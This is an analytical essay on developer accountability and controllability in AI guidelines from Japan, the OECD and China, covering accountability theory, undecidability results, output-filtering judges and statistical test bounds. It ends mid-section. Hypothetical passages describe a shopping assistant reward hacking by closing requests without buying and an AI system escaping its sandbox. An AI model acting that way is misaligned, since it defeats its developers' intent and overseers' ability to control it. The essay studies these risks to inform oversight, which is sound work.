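# Developer accountability in AI guidelines when control cannot be guaranteed

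## What accountability and controllability mean

Many published guidelines on artificial intelligence demand accountability and controllability from developers, the organisations that build AI models and systems. Controllability means that people can supervise, correct, take over from or stop an AI system. An accountable developer explains and justifies its conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Japan's draft guidelines of 2017 contain both demands. The American Bar Association, in *Resolution 604* (2023), urges developers to keep their products under "human authority, oversight, and control", and wants responsible organisations to be accountable for the consequences of their use of AI.

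The demands for accountability and controllability are in tension. A developer trains a modern AI model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and cannot list in advance everything the model will do. Lechterman (2021) points out in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that handing a task to an autonomous machine always means giving up some control over the outcome. This is also the appeal, because the machine may do the job in a way nobody foresaw. So the developer has to answer for behaviour that it shaped but did not fully determine. How much that is worth depends partly on what "accountable" means, and writers on AI use the word very differently. Some mean little more than "morally justifiable", while others mean only that records exist that someone could use to trace how a system performed.

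### Accountability as a relation

Most of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from the study of government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was investigating whether the European Union's institutions answered to anyone, and found that "accountability" had become a catch-all for good governance. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) therefore narrows the term to a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

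Accountability requires a forum, which is a particular person or body, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, so a statement to the world at large does not count. The actor giving the account must feel obliged to come forward, though the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. The forum must also be able to respond to the actor, so one-way communication is not enough.

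Scholars have argued most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a consequence, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to punish, and because a forum can also reward. Bad publicity can also be a consequence.

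Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the stricter view that there is no accountability without a sanction, and uses Magna Carta as an example. The charter of 1215 set up a forum of twenty-five barons, let any four of them bring a complaint to the king, and backed the complaint with the threat of force. Kun worries that AI's makers are powerful enough to refuse to take part in such a process, since neither the market nor the law yet reliably pressures them to do so.

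Applying the model to AI raises the question of who the actor is. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for it. AI adds to the number of people involved. *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 peer-reviewed studies on applications built on large language models, distinguishes the firm that supplies the model, the firm that builds a product with it and the firm that uses the product, and concludes that none of them sees the whole system. A forum can partly avoid this problem by holding an organisation to account as a single body, as courts often do, without first identifying the employee at fault. This approach helps much less when responsibility is spread along a chain of companies than when it lies within one.

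The forum is also hard to define. AI guidelines often name "stakeholders", a word that covers anyone who uses a system or whom it may affect, including third parties who never chose it. There is a good moral case for including so many people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that those who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. But stakeholders as a group have no place to meet and no powers. Bovens doubted whether accounts to clients and interest groups amount to full accountability, because these groups often lack the ability to judge and penalise. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes a three-way relationship as a remedy, in which developers answer to regulators as the forum, the public is a third party with its own standing, and courts often settle disputes over harm.

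### Responsibility, transparency and liability

In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) lists five dimensions of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. Bovens objects that nobody can measure such different things on one scale. Treating them separately is also more useful here, because a developer can satisfy one dimension without satisfying the others.

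Responsibility here means having a task. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) ties it to explicit obligations that someone defines in advance, whereas accountability mostly concerns what the actor later did about them. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for the view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done even when they are not morally responsible for it. If Nissenbaum is right, the "responsibility gap", in which nobody seems fairly to blame for an autonomous machine's act, does not by itself excuse the developer from explaining that act.

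Transparency means making information available. A forum needs that information, but publishing it does not guarantee that anyone with standing will read or understand it. Lechterman reports that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

Liability is a legal matter and usually means owing compensation for harm. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines liability more broadly to include any adverse legal result of acting or failing to act. Whether a company owes compensation is separate from whether it explains what it did.

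### Controllability

Some political scientists define accountability as control, so that an agent is accountable if its principal can direct it. Bovens rejects this definition because orders, budgets and laws all steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. The reason for keeping the two terms separate is even stronger with AI, because people control a machine but a forum holds an organisation to account.

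In ordinary terms, a system is controllable to the degree that people can see what it is doing, correct it, take over from it and shut it down. The International Organization for Standardization's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) breaks the idea down similarly. It covers whether an operator can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, and the process and cost of transferring control.

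Supervising an automated system can take so much effort that it cancels the benefit of automation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of what remains for a human who no longer runs a process by hand: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, since attention drifts and oddities come to look normal. Their example is a "Secretary Agent" that sorts a research leader's mail, drafts replies and books meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every item would save her little work, but if she reviewed only monthly patterns, she would learn of a breach of confidence after it had happened. Baum and colleagues propose that she set rules, limits and conditions for escalation beforehand, inspect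 the record afterwards, and intervene live only when a case meets one of those conditions. This seems sensible, though it relies heavily on her ability to anticipate what could go wrong.

If the same assistant had a payment card, it might order forty laptops when its user wanted four, then email the supplier an unpublished budget. In a controllable version, the order waits for her approval because it exceeds a limit, and she can read the log, cancel the order, revoke the assistant's access to her mailbox or switch it off. In a less controllable version, the order and the email go out within seconds. She can still switch the assistant off, but that only prevents further mistakes.

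None of this settles whether the developer is accountable. It might offer every control a user could want and meet all questions about the laptops with an automated thank-you note. Or the order might have been unstoppable, and the developer might still have to explain to a consumer authority why it shipped the assistant without a spending limit, take follow-up questions, and change the product or pay a fine. The neighbouring ideas separate in the same way:

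- A developer that posts a monthly count of mistaken orders, and hears from nobody with the power to press it, is transparent.
- A developer that owes the customer a refund is liable, even if it never looks into the cause.
- A product manager whose job is to make ordering safe has a responsibility, but if she reports only to her own boss, the customer has no account from anyone.

### Soft law, standards and residual risk

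The bar association's resolution and the OECD principle are soft law, meaning published norms that no court or regulator enforces directly. Soft law can still gain practical force. *LAAF* traces how this happened to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework once federal purchasing guidance, sector regulators and state laws began to refer to it. The European Union's AI Act is ordinary law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for many breaches and higher fines for prohibited practices.

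Whether a norm is binding is a separate question from whether anyone can check compliance with it. A compliance standard here means a set of criteria written by someone other than the developer and specific enough for an outsider to judge whether the developer met them. Kun gives two examples from other industries. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment submit to tests of whether their devices work with other companies' devices because customers would not buy them otherwise, and carmakers accept roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them. In both cases, the tester can fail the product. The OECD text asks for accountability "consistent with the state of the art", which gives a tester much less specific criteria to apply.

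Lechterman concludes that accountability exists mainly to verify that people complied with principles already settled, and that no theory of accountability can supply those principles. When standards are immature, there is no settled basis for holding developers accountable, and when too many compete, developers can pick whichever burdens them least. He still sees value in asking for accounts under these conditions, because they can expose egregious wrongdoing that everyone would condemn and give later rule-makers something to build on. The main issue for AI developers is how much this weaker form of accountability can achieve, since they often give their accounts before anyone has agreed on how to judge them.

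Accountability also covers systems that remain somewhat dangerous. Residual risk is the risk left after all safeguards have been applied, and with AI it is rarely zero. *LAAF* gives the example of a hospital that checks a chatbot's answers against clinical guidelines and sends any answer that scores below 0.85 to a human. An answer with four claims, three of which the guidelines support, scores 0.75 and goes to review. With a threshold of 0.7, the same answer would reach the clinician without human review, while a threshold close to 1 would overwhelm staff with false alarms. Somebody has to choose the threshold and defend the choice, so it is a matter of accountability as much as engineering. The example also has a limit, because nobody can explain or correct an error that they have no means of noticing.

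### Reviews and audits

Outsiders can examine a developer's claims in two ways. In a review, experts read an argument, for instance that the shopping assistant is safe enough to release, and give their opinion of it. Two competent reviewers may disagree without either having made a mistake. In an audit, an independent party checks whether conduct or claims meet stated criteria, such as a rule that every order above €200 must wait for approval.

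Everyday usage is looser than this, and Kun applies "audit" to many kinds of investigation into how an algorithm behaves. But he notes that audits in government, banking and healthcare follow very clear guidelines, and that a study of 435 auditing tools treated choosing the guiding norms as a separate stage, before collecting evidence. He also mentions the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, a criterion that an auditor can apply to a hiring algorithm with simple arithmetic. The rule treats a hiring procedure as suspect when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's.

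An audit may use the developer's own criteria. The auditor can then establish whether the company kept its promise, but has no basis for saying whether the promise was good enough. To assess that, the auditor needs a compliance standard or has to fall back on a reviewer's judgement.

### The parts of an accountability arrangement

The word "judgement" in Bovens's definition implies a standard, though the definition does not list one separately. He observes that courts provide the least ambiguous kind of accountability because detailed legal standards guide them. Later writers make the standard explicit. Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes accountability as establishing facts, applying normative standards to conduct and being able to sanction conduct that falls short. In *LAAF*, an accountability relation exists only if it has an actor, a forum, standards,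 a process and implications.

Accountability for an AI developer has five parts: a duty, an account, a checker, a standard and a consequence. The duty requires the developer to act on control and report on it. Without that duty, the developer can stop reporting when the news is bad. The account must give reasons and evidence to someone who can reply. The checker needs enough access and independence to question what the developer has written, and a standard to judge it against, or it can offer only an opinion. If there is no consequence, the developer can ignore even a damning judgment. Across the studies in *LAAF*, researchers give the most attention to disclosure and human oversight and the least to enforcement and redress.

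## How AI guidelines word the two duties

Japan raised controllability and accountability internationally in April 2016, when it hosted the G7 information and communication ministers. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* listed eight one-line principles on a single page. The third was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The eighth made researchers and developers responsible for "accomplishing accountability" to users and other stakeholders. Neither principle included a condition or an exception.

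### From "ensuring" to "paying attention"

The ministers agreed to continue the discussion, and in October 2016 the Japanese ministry convened academics, lawyers and executives to prepare a fuller text. In July 2017 they published the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), which has nine principles and a comment on each. The new wording on control was "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." The wording on accountability was that developers "should make efforts to fulfill" their accountability to stakeholders, including users.

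These verbs are much weaker. A developer can pay attention to controllability and still release a system that nobody can stop. The English text is a tentative translation, but the Japanese is no firmer. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2019 comparison table of AI guidelines, *AIガイドライン比較表*, uses *ryūi suru* (to bear in mind) and *tsutomeru* (to endeavour). The drafters used firmer wording for human dignity, which developers "should respect", with no mention of effort.

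The Conference thought the principles unsuitable as a basis for regulation because AI technology was still developing, so it offered them as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". It also wanted to spare developers any excessive burden while the technology was changing quickly. Executives from IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan, Google, NEC and Hitachi sat on the Conference and may have softened the industry's obligations, but a text that needed the approval of seven governments would probably have ended up with weaker verbs anyway.

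### Controllability in the 2017 draft

In its comment on controllability, the Conference first encourages developers to test systems in advance through verification, which checks a system's formal consistency, and validation, which checks whether it works in substance. It names two risks to look for. One is reward hacking, where a system formally achieves its goal but not what the developer intended. For example, a shopping assistant that earns a reward for every closed purchase request might learn to close requests without buying anything. The other is that the system changes through learning once people are using it, and then behaves in ways the developer did not intend.

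Advance testing only partly addresses this second risk. The Conference defines AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use, so any system the draft covers may come to differ from the version the developer tested. The suggested method is to experiment in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a sandbox (an isolated environment for trying out software), before the system enters practical use. Such an experiment can show how the system behaves at first, and perhaps how it tends to change, but not everything it will learn from its users.

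The comment therefore also covers control during operation. Developers should pay attention to whether supervision works, such as monitoring and warnings, and whether countermeasures work, such as shutting the system down, disconnecting it from networks or repairing it. The list is sensible because it requires developers to consider whether a stop button is effective, and because it includes disconnection, which matters when a system can act on other computers.

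The 2016 proposal called for control "by humans". In the draft, "other trustworthy AI systems" may also supervise and intervene. A practical argument for this change is that no person can read every action of a fast system. However, the developer now needs grounds for trusting the supervising system, and the draft has no test of trustworthiness.

The main qualifier is that all this applies "to the extent possible in light of the characteristics of the technologies" that the developer adopts. The English sentence leaves unclear whether developers should look into the matter as far as they can, or whether the shutdown and the monitoring need to be effective only as far as the technology allows. An unreliable stop button is a defect on the first reading, but on the second it may be all that the technology permits. Other wording in the comment is also soft, since it only "encourages" developers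 to "pay attention".

### Accountability in the 2017 draft

The Conference grouped its principles by purpose, placing controllability among those meant to reduce risk and accountability among those meant to improve acceptance by users. In its comment on accountability, the Conference gives gaining users' trust as the reason for the principle. This aim is narrower than the one Bovens had in mind. A developer that explains itself to win trust has a motive to stop once people trust it, but a forum may need an explanation precisely because trusting the developer would be a mistake.

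What developers should do is fairly concrete:

- They give users information that helps them choose and use an AI system.
- They explain the technical characteristics of their systems.
- They seek feedback and hear different views in dialogue with a range of stakeholders.
- They share information with companies that offer services using their systems.

Under the draft, developers should explain and listen with regard to principles 1 to 8. Controllability is the third principle, so a developer can't satisfy the draft by publishing a general statement about responsible AI that leaves out control. If the shopping assistant from the previous section orders forty laptops instead of four, its user can reasonably ask what the developer tested, who can interrupt an order and whether the interruption works.

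The dialogue also lets stakeholders answer back, which Bovens considers essential. But the draft doesn't specify who would judge the developer's answers or set any consequence for a bad one. Under a footnote to the transparency principle, developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and readers should take trade secrets into account. Outsiders may therefore be told that a shutdown function exists and works but be unable to check.

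### Closed spaces and missing standards

The draft doesn't apply to development in closed spaces with sufficient security. The Conference justified this exemption by citing academic freedom and the smaller effect of such work on society. Developers become subject to the guidelines once they connect a system to a network.

The exemption for closed spaces fits awkwardly with the comment on controllability, because the experiments that developers should run before release take place in these same spaces. Presumably the results become part of what the developer explains later. A developer that tests a system, finds it hard to control and never connects it to a network does not have to account for it under the draft, which seems right as long as the system stays contained. If the system can get out of its sandbox, the space was not secure enough to qualify for the exemption, and the developer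 may discover this only after it escapes.

The Conference looked to others for more precise criteria. In an attachment on stakeholders' roles, it expected standardisation bodies to "prepare and release recommended models that conform to the Guidelines". A recommended model for controllability might have specified how quickly a shutdown must take effect, or how a developer should test it. The draft specifies neither. Its comment on safety refers developers to relevant international standards, and its comments on security and privacy mention OECD guidelines, but it makes no such reference under controllability or accountability. Little existed to refer to in 2017, so an outsider had no standard for judging compliance with either duty.

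### Controllability in Japan's 2026 guidelines

The current Japanese text still includes both duties. In April 2024 the government merged the 2017 draft with two other sets of guidelines. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued version 1.2 of the merged text, *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), on 31 March 2026. In 2025 Japan passed a law promoting AI, but these guidelines remain soft law. The two ministries argue that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules might inhibit innovation, so they set goals and leave the methods to companies.

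Controllability is now one item under safety rather than a separate principle. Companies should "ensure controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", including through periodic and objective monitoring. The wording again uses "ensure" and mentions humans, as it did in 2016. The qualifier "as necessary" is new, and what is necessary depends on the characteristics and purpose of the AI and on how severe and how likely a violation of people's rights would be.

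This wording improves on the 2017 version because a developer now has to consider how much control the danger requires, as well as how much the technology allows. Forty unwanted laptops can be returned, but a wrong dose of medicine may be irreversible, so a system that handles doses needs a stronger human check than one that orders laptops, even if both use the same underlying model. The document that says "ensure" is still voluntary, and nobody outside the company decides what is necessary.

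A second item under safety goes further, saying that companies should develop, provide or use AI "within the range in which the AI business actor can control". The safer reading is that companies should set limits on use and keep their systems inside them, because the item appears under the heading of proper use and the rest of the sentence is about preventing damage from uses outside the intended purpose. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) also ties the range of control to preventing that kind of damage. Taken literally, though, the item would stop a developer from building a system that it cannot control, and "to the extent possible" would be a much weaker excuse. This is the closest the Japanese texts come to limiting what a developer may build, but it is less useful because nobody has defined the range.

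The ministries acknowledge that companies cannot fully eliminate security vulnerabilities or bias. They list avoiding, reducing, transferring and accepting a risk as possible responses. They want companies to decide beforehand what to do if a system's safety is in danger, so that they can act quickly.

### The 2026 accountability principle

The accountability principle has grown far more than the one on controllability. Companies should carry out their accountability to stakeholders "within reasonable extent", according to their role and the degree of risk. In a footnote, the ministries move disclosure of information to the transparency principle and define accountability as taking actual and legal responsibility for AI, together with creating the conditions for doing so. This is close to what the previous section called responsibility and liability. In substance, though, most of the principle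 is still about explaining, and it has six parts:

- **Traceability.** Companies make it possible to trace the origin of data and the decisions taken during development and use, as far as this is reasonable and technically possible.
- **Explanation.** They regularly explain to stakeholders how they follow the guidelines, in a form suited to what those people know.
- **A responsible person.** Each company appoints someone to carry out its accountability.
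- **Division of responsibility.** Contracts or voluntary commitments make clear which company answers for what.
- **Action for stakeholders.** Where necessary, companies publish their policies, take comments on incorrect output and report on how they handle cases that affect people's interests.
- **Records.** They keep documents on all of this for a set period, ready for use when someone needs them.

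Under the second part, unlike the 2017 draft, companies should tell stakeholders whether they have found any risk that keeps them from implementing the principles, and to what extent. For safety, they should describe known risks and countermeasures. A developer that cannot fully ensure control would therefore have to report that shortfall, which is much more informative than a description of its safeguards. The weakness is that the developer also decides what counts as a shortfall.

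According to a footnote, it is desirable for companies to respond appropriately when people disadvantaged by an AI system's evaluation or prediction ask for information, and companies must obey a court's disclosure order. Such an order is the only means mentioned in the principle by which an outsider can compel a company to answer, and its force comes from the law rather than the guidelines.

### What AI developers owe in particular

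The ministries divide companies into AI developers, AI providers (which build the systems into products and services) and AI business users. A company can have several of these roles at once. The ministries give developers special attention because developers can design and modify models directly. They say developers should study the possible effects of their AI "in advance as much as possible", set requirements for how it performs in unexpected environments, and plan how to limit risks such as losing control of a connected robot.

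Developers should also state the scope within which their AI is safe to use, and pass on information about failures, their causes and what is being done about them. The ministries want developers to keep records that would help them explain their involvement if something unexpected happens. Developers should document their development processes and algorithms, as far as possible in a form that third parties can use for validation. According to a note, they do not have to disclose every document.

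The part on developers' accountability mainly concerns what they should explain to providers. Developers should warn providers that the quality of a system's output may change significantly once people start using it, and that this creates risks. Providers then inform business users, who inform the other people concerned. In the laptop example, the supplier who received the confidential budget would turn first to the company that used the assistant. That company depends on what its provider passed on, and the provider depends on the developer. This arrangement is practical because the developer may not know that the supplier exists. But a warning can get lost at each step, and the person at the end has the least chance of asking the developer questions.

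Under the general principle, developers formally remain accountable to all stakeholders, but the chain shows where the ministries expect most of the explaining to happen. Developers of the most advanced systems can also report publicly under the Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct, a set of commitments agreed by the G7.

The ministries help companies put the principles into practice but do not test whether they have done so. Their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) contains goals such as being able to explain how each AI system operates and "considering proactive disclosure" of how the company governs AI. Companies may adapt the checklist and worksheet provided, and use only the worksheet items they need. According to the guidelines, companies may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate. That can be a real penalty for a consumer brand, but it is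 probably a weak one for a developer whose name the affected person never sees.

### The same duties elsewhere

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center surveyed 36 prominent sets of AI principles. Accountability was a theme in 97% of the documents and human control of technology in 69%. The survey predates today's AI agents, and it counts themes without measuring their strength, so a vague hope could count the same as a firm duty.

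The OECD principles of 2019 show how much the wording can differ in strength. The ministry's comparison table places Japan's controllability principle next to an OECD provision on safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and consistent with the state of the art. Human determination is related to controllability but not the same, since a person may be free to make the final decision and still have no means of stopping the system. Under the OECD's accountability principle, "AI actors", the organisations and individuals active in a system's life cycle, should answer for the system's proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art.

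The OECD principle makes AI actors accountable for the "proper functioning" of AI systems. This is a stronger requirement than anything in the 2017 Japanese draft because it covers the result as well as the explanation. The OECD's commentary adds that accountability after a bad outcome also implies acting to secure a better one in future. The principle does not specify to whom AI actors are accountable.

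The OECD revised its principles in 2024 to deal with general-purpose and generative AI. The revised *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* adds a call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is much closer to controllability in the Japanese sense, though the mechanisms need to be in place only "as appropriate". The revision also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

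In June 2019, China's National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, an expert committee that the government had set up that February, published eight principles for AI governance. CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) lists "safety and controllability" and "shared responsibility" among them. The committee addressed the principles to "all stakeholders concerned with AI development", so no single group carries the duty. The controllability principle calls for continuous improvement, which implies that control is incomplete. The shared responsibility principle calls for accountability mechanisms that clarify what developers, users and recipients of AI are each responsible for.

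The same committee's 2021 ethical norms are more absolute. Under them, people should be able to end an AI system's operation at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. Humans are also ultimately responsible, and those involved should not evade reviews of their responsibility. The table compares these texts.

| Text | Who owes the duties | To whom they account | Control and its qualifier | Accountability and its qualifier |
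|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2016 | Researchers and developers | Users and other stakeholders | Ensure control by humans; no qualifier | "Accomplish" it; no qualifier |
| Japan, 2017 | Developers | Stakeholders, including users | Pay attention to it, "to the extent possible" given the technology | Make efforts to inform, explain and hold dialogue |
| Japan, 2026 | Developers, providers and business users | Stakeholders, including third parties; developers chiefly to providers | Ensure it "as necessary", given the AI and the risk to rights | Trace, explain and document "within reasonable extent", by role and risk |
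| OECD, 2019 | AI actors | Nobody named | Safeguards suited to the context and the state of the art | Answer for proper functioning, by role, context and state of the art |
| OECD, 2024 | AI actors | Nobody named | Also override, repair or decommission, "as appropriate" | Same qualifiers, with traceability and risk management added |
| China, 2019 | All stakeholders in AI development | Nobody named | Improve it continuously | Mechanisms that clarify each party's responsibility; no qualifier |
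| China, 2021 | Those who manage, develop, supply or use AI | Nobody named | People can stop AI at any time; no qualifier | Do not evade reviews; no qualifier |

Leaving out a qualifier does not make a text more demanding in practice. A developer can't honestly promise that an AI system will always remain under human control, so an absolute duty encourages it either to overstate what it can do or to treat the duty as an aspiration. A qualified duty allows the developer to answer honestly, but its value depends on who decides what the qualifier requires.

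### How the qualifying phrases work

"To the extent possible" is the wording most generous to developers, because it takes the technology as given even though the developer chose it. Suppose a company can build its shopping assistant in two ways. In one, the model proposes orders, and ordinary software with a fixed spending limit places them. In the other, the model operates a web browser freely and pays by itself. The second design may be more capable, but it gives people fewer chances to step in. A company that picks it has reduced what is possible and, under the 2017 wording, perhaps also what it should do. The Conference even made it a founding idea that guidelines should not hinder development based on specific technologies. The 2026 advice to stay within the range of control helps, since a company that takes it seriously has to consider control when it chooses the design.

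"State of the art" is harder to exploit. It refers to what the field can do, so a developer that has fallen behind cannot use its own limitations as an excuse. The standard also rises as the field improves, without anyone rewriting the principle. But if no one in the field has a reliable way to supervise a certain kind of system, every developer of such systems has an excuse, and nothing in the phrase suggests that they should perhaps wait.

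The phrase "within reasonable extent" lets developers limit what they do on grounds of cost, effort or confidentiality. Some limits are unavoidable, since a developer cannot answer every question from every person its system affects. The ministries recognized that companies could cite trade secrets to avoid the duty. In the transparency principle, they allow companies to withhold algorithms and source code but still require them to meet the demands of explainability and accountability.

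Qualifiers that refer to roles and risk are easier to defend. The developer of a spelling checker shouldn't have the same duties as the developer of a hospital system, and a company can't be responsible for parts of a product it didn't work on. But after an accident, each company in the chain can claim that its own role was the smaller one. The 2026 guidelines address this with contracts that divide responsibility in advance. These contracts bind the companies that signed them, but an injured bystander is usually not a party to them.

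None of these texts specifies who decides how much was possible, necessary or reasonable. The developer makes the initial decision, and it has an interest in the answer. The accountability duty is therefore more important for letting stakeholders question that decision than for winning their trust. If a developer relies on "to the extent possible", stakeholders can ask what it tried, which safer design it rejected and why it could not achieve more control. The 2017 draft supports such questions because it includes controllability among the principles that developers should explain. To answer them, a developer needs evidence of how much control it has over its system.

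## How far a developer can vouch for control

A developer can gather evidence of control by proving properties of its system or by testing it. A proof gives certainty, but only about narrow properties of systems that someone can fully analyse. Tests work on almost any system, but they leave a margin of error, and their results may not hold in actual use.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice, a doctoral student at Syracuse University, proved that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

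No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever spend more than €200. Suppose one could. For any program that buys nothing, we could write a second program that runs the first to its end and then orders a €10,000 server. The second program breaks the limit only if the first one finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

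*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, applies the theorem to rules that a company might set for an AI agent, such as using only approved software interfaces or staying within a refund limit. It defines the "accountability gap" as the difference between the guarantees governance systems offer and those they can prove, and attributes the gap to mathematics rather than to poor engineering. This is right about a checker that must handle every possible program, but a company that sells one shopping assistant needs to check only that assistant.

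### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier systems.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without being asked, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. He claims that none of these types can guarantee both safety and control.

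His proof for the case of explicit control is a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, people are no longer in charge, and he regards the two types in between as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control. He adds impossibility results from a dozen other fields, including Rice's theorem.

The paradox proves little, because no person could carry out that order either and the paradox has no bearing on whether a switch cuts the power. The trade-off is more persuasive, because a car that takes every order literally is dangerous on a highway, while one that interprets orders will sometimes get them wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "fully controllable", and he expects that a more capable system could trade some capability for some control and then be useful at limited risk. Today's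 AI models are somewhere between a tic-tac-toe program and superintelligence, so his argument doesn't settle how controllable they are.

### Proofs about particular systems

The usual reply is that developers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who agrees that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space, but points out that the task is to design one. Designers can choose a system whose properties they can prove.

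Yampolskiy grants this in theory but doubts it will happen. A leading machine learning conference may draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance that a safety-minded designer would build the first general AI would be about 9%. The estimate is crude because workshop attendance is weak evidence of how the few companies that can build such systems work. His worry still applies to current AI, because training produces a program that nobody designed in detail. A developer knows far more about its own model than about a machine from outer space, but much less than it would need to know for Russell's reply to hold.

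*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general checker exists and proposes building systems from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always finishes. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check the output for all 2^L possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has more than 10^300 possible values.

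Their easier method is to filter the model's outputs with a separate program, which they call a judge. The judge checks each output against a rule before the output takes effect, and substitutes a harmless default if it breaks the rule. The combined system follows the rule whatever the model produces. For example, a developer could give the shopping assistant a judge that blocks every order above €200. If every order has to pass through the judge, the developer can prove, without understanding the model, that the limit holds.

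The hard part is writing the rule. A developer can easily program "no order above €200", but not "only what the user wanted". Melo and colleagues warn that a model in an agent loop, where it keeps acting on the results of its earlier steps, may never stop, and that a rule defined for one output does not cover the whole sequence. For example, fifty orders of €150 each would all pass the €200 check. The developer can also cap the number of steps, which guarantees that the loop ends, and cap total spending.

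A system is aligned if it does what its designers intended. In the 2024 version of their paper, Melo and colleagues state that a guarantee of halting doesn't make a system aligned. The guarantee only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is aligned, and perhaps not in a practical amount of time. The title of the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is therefore stronger than this argument supports.

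Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a proof covers only one fixed system at one moment. He argues that if a general AI can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. A supervising AI doesn't solve this, because one that could audit a fully general AI would itself be fully general and need the same check. Japan's 2017 draft allowed "other trustworthy AI systems" to supervise. On this argument, such systems might still reduce the danger, but they could not provide the missing proof.

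This preprint is about systems far more general than a shopping assistant. A company avoids much of the problem if it releases a fixed version and repeats its checks before each update, but not if its system keeps learning from customers. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes that Rice's theorem can in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. If he is right, one argument that checking for such traits is impossible fails, but developers still have no working way to do it.

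In practice, a developer can prove that narrow rules hold when ordinary software enforces them around the model, but it has to test the model's own choices. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider largely shares Yampolskiy's conclusion and recommends accepting a small but non-zero error rate rather than seeking complete control. The developer then has to show how small that rate is.

### What a clean test record shows

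Suppose a developer runs its shopping assistant 300 times and sees no unwanted order. The failure rate may be zero, or the developer may have been lucky. The developer can use statistics to put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate.

Let p be the unknown probability that a single run fails. The probability that one run goes well is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

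(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be more than 95%. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A company whose assistant handles a million purchases therefore can't rule out as many as 10,000 failures on this evidence.

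The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be much lower. But a flawed product can also easily pass every test. An assistant that fails once in every 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million purchases.

The number of tests grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls:

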